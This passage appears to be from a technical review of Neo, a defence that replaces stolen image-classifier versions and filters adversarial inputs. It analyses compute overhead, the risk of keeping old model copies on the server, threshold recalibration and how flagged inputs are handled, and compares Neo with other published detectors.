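A busy service could skip most of the extra passes without changing any of the filter's decisions. If the live version gives the label it picks a high enough probability (above 61% for a threshold of 0.5), the filter cannot flag the input, so the service doesn't need to run the old versions.

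If 20% of inputs fall below that probability, the average after seven breaches is 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.4 passes per input, and the service needs 24 processors instead of 80. A lower threshold would save fewer processors, because more inputs would need the full comparison. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the filter flags 5% of clean inputs, so at least that many always need the full comparison.

Shan and colleagues do not discuss this shortcut, and it has two weaknesses. First, an attacker could time the answers and learn from a slow one that the live version was unsure of its label. The attackers in the tests could not learn this much from a query. The owner could make every answer take the same time, but the shortcut would then save computing but no time. Second, an attacker could send many ambiguous pictures to force the service to run all eight networks, so the owner would need some spare capacity.

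### Stolen models kept on the server

The filter also creates a security risk, because the server must keep working copies of the stolen versions alongside the live one. Suppose six thieves have each stolen one version, and a seventh, who has no contact with the others, breaks in while version 7 is live. Because the server holds all seven versions, this thief can build attacks that Neo catches only 81% of the time on CIFAR10. The next filter would catch nearly all of the thief's attacks if the server held only version 7. Storing the old versions does no further harm if the earlier thieves have already published them.

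Shan and colleagues write that a recovery leaves only the new version on the deployment server, but their filter also needs the old ones. An owner could move the old versions to a second machine and keep only the new one on the deployment server. The deployment server would send each picture to the second machine and receive only a yes or no, so a thief would have to break into both machines to get every version. This adds some network delay, and it helps only if the two machines do not share passwords or administrators. The Neo tests do not cover this setup.

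Shan and colleagues considered a filter that needs no old versions. It would start from the incoming picture and follow the gradient of the live version's loss downhill to the nearest minimum. An attack picture already lies at the corresponding minimum of the stolen version's loss. If the loss is equal at both minima, the live version's minimum loss can stand in for the stolen version's loss on the picture. The drop in the live version's loss from the picture to that minimum then approximates the filter's usual score.

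They rejected this design because the valleys may not be equally deep and because the search needs several gradient calculations for every input, which they consider far too much computation. A gradient calculation takes roughly as long as three passes, so a ten-step search would take about as long as 30 passes, compared with eight for the ordinary filter after seven breaches.

The computing needed for the search does not grow with the number of breaches, and an owner could run it only on inputs the live version is unsure about. If those make up 20% of the traffic, the average is about seven passes per input. A more serious objection is that the search would probably find a low minimum near an ambiguous clean picture too, because an attack also works by making small changes that lower the loss. The score would then be close to the live version's loss alone, and the filter would flag blurred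 pictures from many honest users.

### Training the replacements

Ding and colleagues timed training on the same kind of graphics card. The table gives the time for one epoch, normally one pass through the training data. The pool of 50 holds their candidate replacements, and TRS trains all its models together.

| Task | Ordinary model | One version with hidden data | Pool of 50 | TRS, eight models |
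|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 34.6 s | 34.8 s | 29 min | over 100 min |
| Skin lesions | 193.5 s | 334 s | 4.6 h | over 16 h |
| Face recognition | 62.1 s | 112.5 s | 1.5 h | over 16 h |

Hidden data add almost nothing to the training time for CIFAR10, but they add 73% for skin lesions and 81% for faces. The extra images cannot explain the two large increases, since they number only 20% of one label's training images. The face-recognition times also seem too short for full passes through the data, because training on 587,137 images in 62 seconds would be about 200 times as fast as the training for skin lesions.

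Each CIFAR10 version trained for 20 epochs, which takes about 12 minutes on one GPU, so training the pool of 50 takes nearly ten hours. The pool supplies a sequence of eight versions, or about six trained candidates for each version in the sequence. A Neo version trains for 100 epochs, which would take about an hour at the same speed, but Neo needs only one new version per breach.

The other preparation is quick if the owner protects only one label. Generating 2,000 hidden images takes 71 seconds for CIFAR10 and 14 minutes for skin lesions. Choosing the next version takes under 6 minutes for CIFAR10 and under 15 for the other two tasks. Most of that time is spent building attacks on the stolen versions and trying them on the candidates. But every protected label in every candidate needs its own hidden images. For a pool of 50 candidates, generating them takes about an hour for one CIFAR10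 label and ten hours for all ten. At the same speed, all 1,000 ImageNet labels would take 41 days.

### Before or after a breach

An owner can train the next version in advance or wait until a breach occurs. Waiting avoids work that may never be needed, but the owner must either keep serving the stolen model during training or shut the service down. Training may take an hour for a small task. An ImageNet version of Neo trains for 100 epochs on 1.28 million images, which would take about 36 hours even at 1,000 images a second. Ding and colleagues recommend training in advance to avoid this delay, especially for large models.

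The owner can prepare the filter in advance as well. If version 3 is live, the next filter will compare version 4 with versions 1 to 3, and the owner already has all four. The owner can also have the threshold ready, provided the traffic has not changed since the last calibration. When a breach occurs, the owner only has to load the new version and its filter. Until then, the spare versions must stay off the deployment server, or the thief will get them too.

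An owner with a spare ready can also replace the live version on the day a breach is suspected and investigate afterwards. Fireworks took about a month to confirm publicly that its first intrusion had involved models. If the suspicion proves wrong, the owner has used up one version. If it remains unresolved, the retired version has to go into the filter, which requires another model pass on every input and leaves another model for a later thief to steal.

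The owner should also move the training data offline before the first breach. In the Neo procedure, the owner does this only after completing a recovery, when a thief may already have copied the data. Keeping the data offline is easy if the owner trains on a separate machine and copies only the finished models to the server.

### Keeping the threshold up to date

Recalibration takes little computing. With 500 clean pictures and eight 5 ms passes per picture, it takes 20 seconds. A target false-positive rate of 0.1% needs about 25,000 pictures, which would take 43 minutes at the ImageNet speed. Recalibration takes more staff time than computing time, because someone has to collect recent inputs and make sure they contain no attacks.

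*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* shows what can happen if an owner skips this work. Its detector, SAEgis, was calibrated on everyday images with a target false-positive rate of 2%, then tested on medical images. In one test, its precision (the share of flagged images that were attacks) dropped to 69%. It caught 92 of 100 attacks, so it must have wrongly flagged about 41 of the 100 clean images. In another test, with features selected using a different attack, the clean medical images scored lower than the everyday ones. The threshold was therefore too high, and the detector caught only 66% of the attacks. The owner of a service would probably notice the false alarms in the first case but would get no such warning in the second.

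### What to do with a flagged input

The filters in Neo and the follow-up system block the inputs they flag, and neither paper describes any further check on them. Refusing an input is quick, but it turns away honest users whose inputs are wrongly flagged and lets attackers learn which images fail. Giving flagged and accepted inputs the same visible response would make it harder for an attacker to find the filter's threshold through repeated queries.

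People can review flagged pictures when there are few of them, but not at a busy service that produces tens of thousands of false alarms a day. Reviewers only have to label each picture themselves and compare their label with the model's, so they don't need to spot the attacker's change, which may be invisible. This is easy when the model has labelled a cat as a dog, but labelling a skin lesion takes a specialist.

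The owner can also send flagged inputs to a slower automatic check, much as Gmail sends attachments to specialised malware scanners. If the filter flags 5% of inputs, a second check equivalent to 20 passes adds an average of one pass per input. *AdROD* (2026) uses a similar design to protect the object detectors in self-driving cars. A quick anomaly check runs on every frame and adds about 3% of an ordinary pass, while a group of additional models runs only when needed. The overhead still averaged about five passes, compared with almost 97 for ObjectSeeker, an existing defence that analyses many partly masked copies of each frame.

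A second check that can release inputs will also release some attacks. After seven breaches on CIFAR10, Neo's filter catches 81% of the attacks that fool the new version. If the second check also flags 90% of those, the combined detection rate is 73%, and end-to-end attack success rises from 16.5% to about 23%, above the 20% limit. The owner could compensate by lowering the filter's threshold, since the second check would clear many of the additional false alarms.

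Some services can answer first and check afterwards. *AdvScan* (2026) detects attacks on microcontrollers by measuring the chip's power consumption. It can run alongside the classifier without delaying the answer, but an attack may then take effect briefly before the alarm. A moderation system could use Neo's filter this way and remove a prohibited picture a moment after it appears. A face scanner that unlocks a door would have to check first, because otherwise the door would open before the filter detected the attack.

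### Overheads of recent detectors

Most detectors published in 2025 and 2026 add a fixed overhead because they do not compare an input with earlier versions of the model. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector for CLIP-type models, which score how well an image matches a text. The detector looks for unusual patterns in an image's scores on a fixed set of general text prompts, and its full version also examines three slightly altered copies of the image.

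The table compares this detector and AdvScan with Neo. All times are for single images. For the CLIP-type model, the time without the detector includes a simple confidence check.

| Detector | Protected model | Hardware | Without detector | With detector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo, one breach | ResNet-18 | Titan RTX | 5 ms | 10 ms | 2.0 |
| Neo, seven breaches | ResNet-18 | Titan RTX | 5 ms | 40 ms | 8.0 |
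| Neo, seven breaches | Inception ResNet | Titan RTX | 13 ms | 104 ms | 8.0 |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far, original image only | CLIP type | A100 | 5.9 ms | 12.8 ms | 2.2 |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far, with three copies | CLIP type | A100 | 5.9 ms | 29.3 ms | 5.0 |
| *AdvScan* | Small network | Microcontroller | 0.96 ms | 2.6 ms | 2.7 |

The ratios are easier to compare than the times because the hardware differs so much. After one breach, Neo's ratio is about the same as that of the fastest other detector. It equals the three-copy detector's ratio after four breaches and is higher after that.

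Each altered copy takes one more pass through the CLIP-type model and adds about 5.5 ms, so using the copies more than doubles the delay. In a test on CIFAR10 with ordinary PGD attacks, adding the features from the copies and one minor feature raised the detection rate from 86.6% to 92.9% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

Processing images in batches lowers the time per image. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) reports 9.1 ms per image in batches of 64 on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. *KoALA* (2025) adds even less. It increased the time for a batch of 128 images from 0.27 to 0.32 seconds with ResNet-18, and from 1.03 to 1.09 seconds with CLIP. But a fast detector can still mishandle many clean images. KoALA's ResNet-18 version handled only 74.5% of them correctly, even after fine-tuning to reduce false alarms.

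The number of passes can also be a poor guide to delay. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) makes only one pass through a ResNet but takes 0.12 seconds per image, more than Neo needs for an ImageNet picture after seven breaches. Zhou and colleagues found something similar in tests on groups of 50 images. The full test took 0.13 seconds per group on CIFAR10 and 0.77 seconds on ImageNet, mostly to measure sensitivity to noise. The test of how widely the features spread is much faster, but adaptive attacks usually get past it. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the full test only on small samples of traffic.

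Detectors also differ in how much they add to the size of the model. Yun and colleagues compared four detectors for a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR10. Their own added 1.49 times the size of the protected model, compared with 4.81 times for an older detector called LNG and 11.91 times for another called BEYOND. After seven breaches, Neo adds 7 times the model's size because the server holds seven extra copies of the network.

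GraphRectify, the detector that Vashagh and Razavi-Far adapt to each new model, also keeps an old model running. Every input passes through both the new model and the one they first trained the detector for. They call this extra pass the main practical drawback and suggest training a smaller network to replace the old model. If the owner always adapts the detector from the same original model, each input needs about two passes however often the model changes, and a thief finds only one old model on the server.
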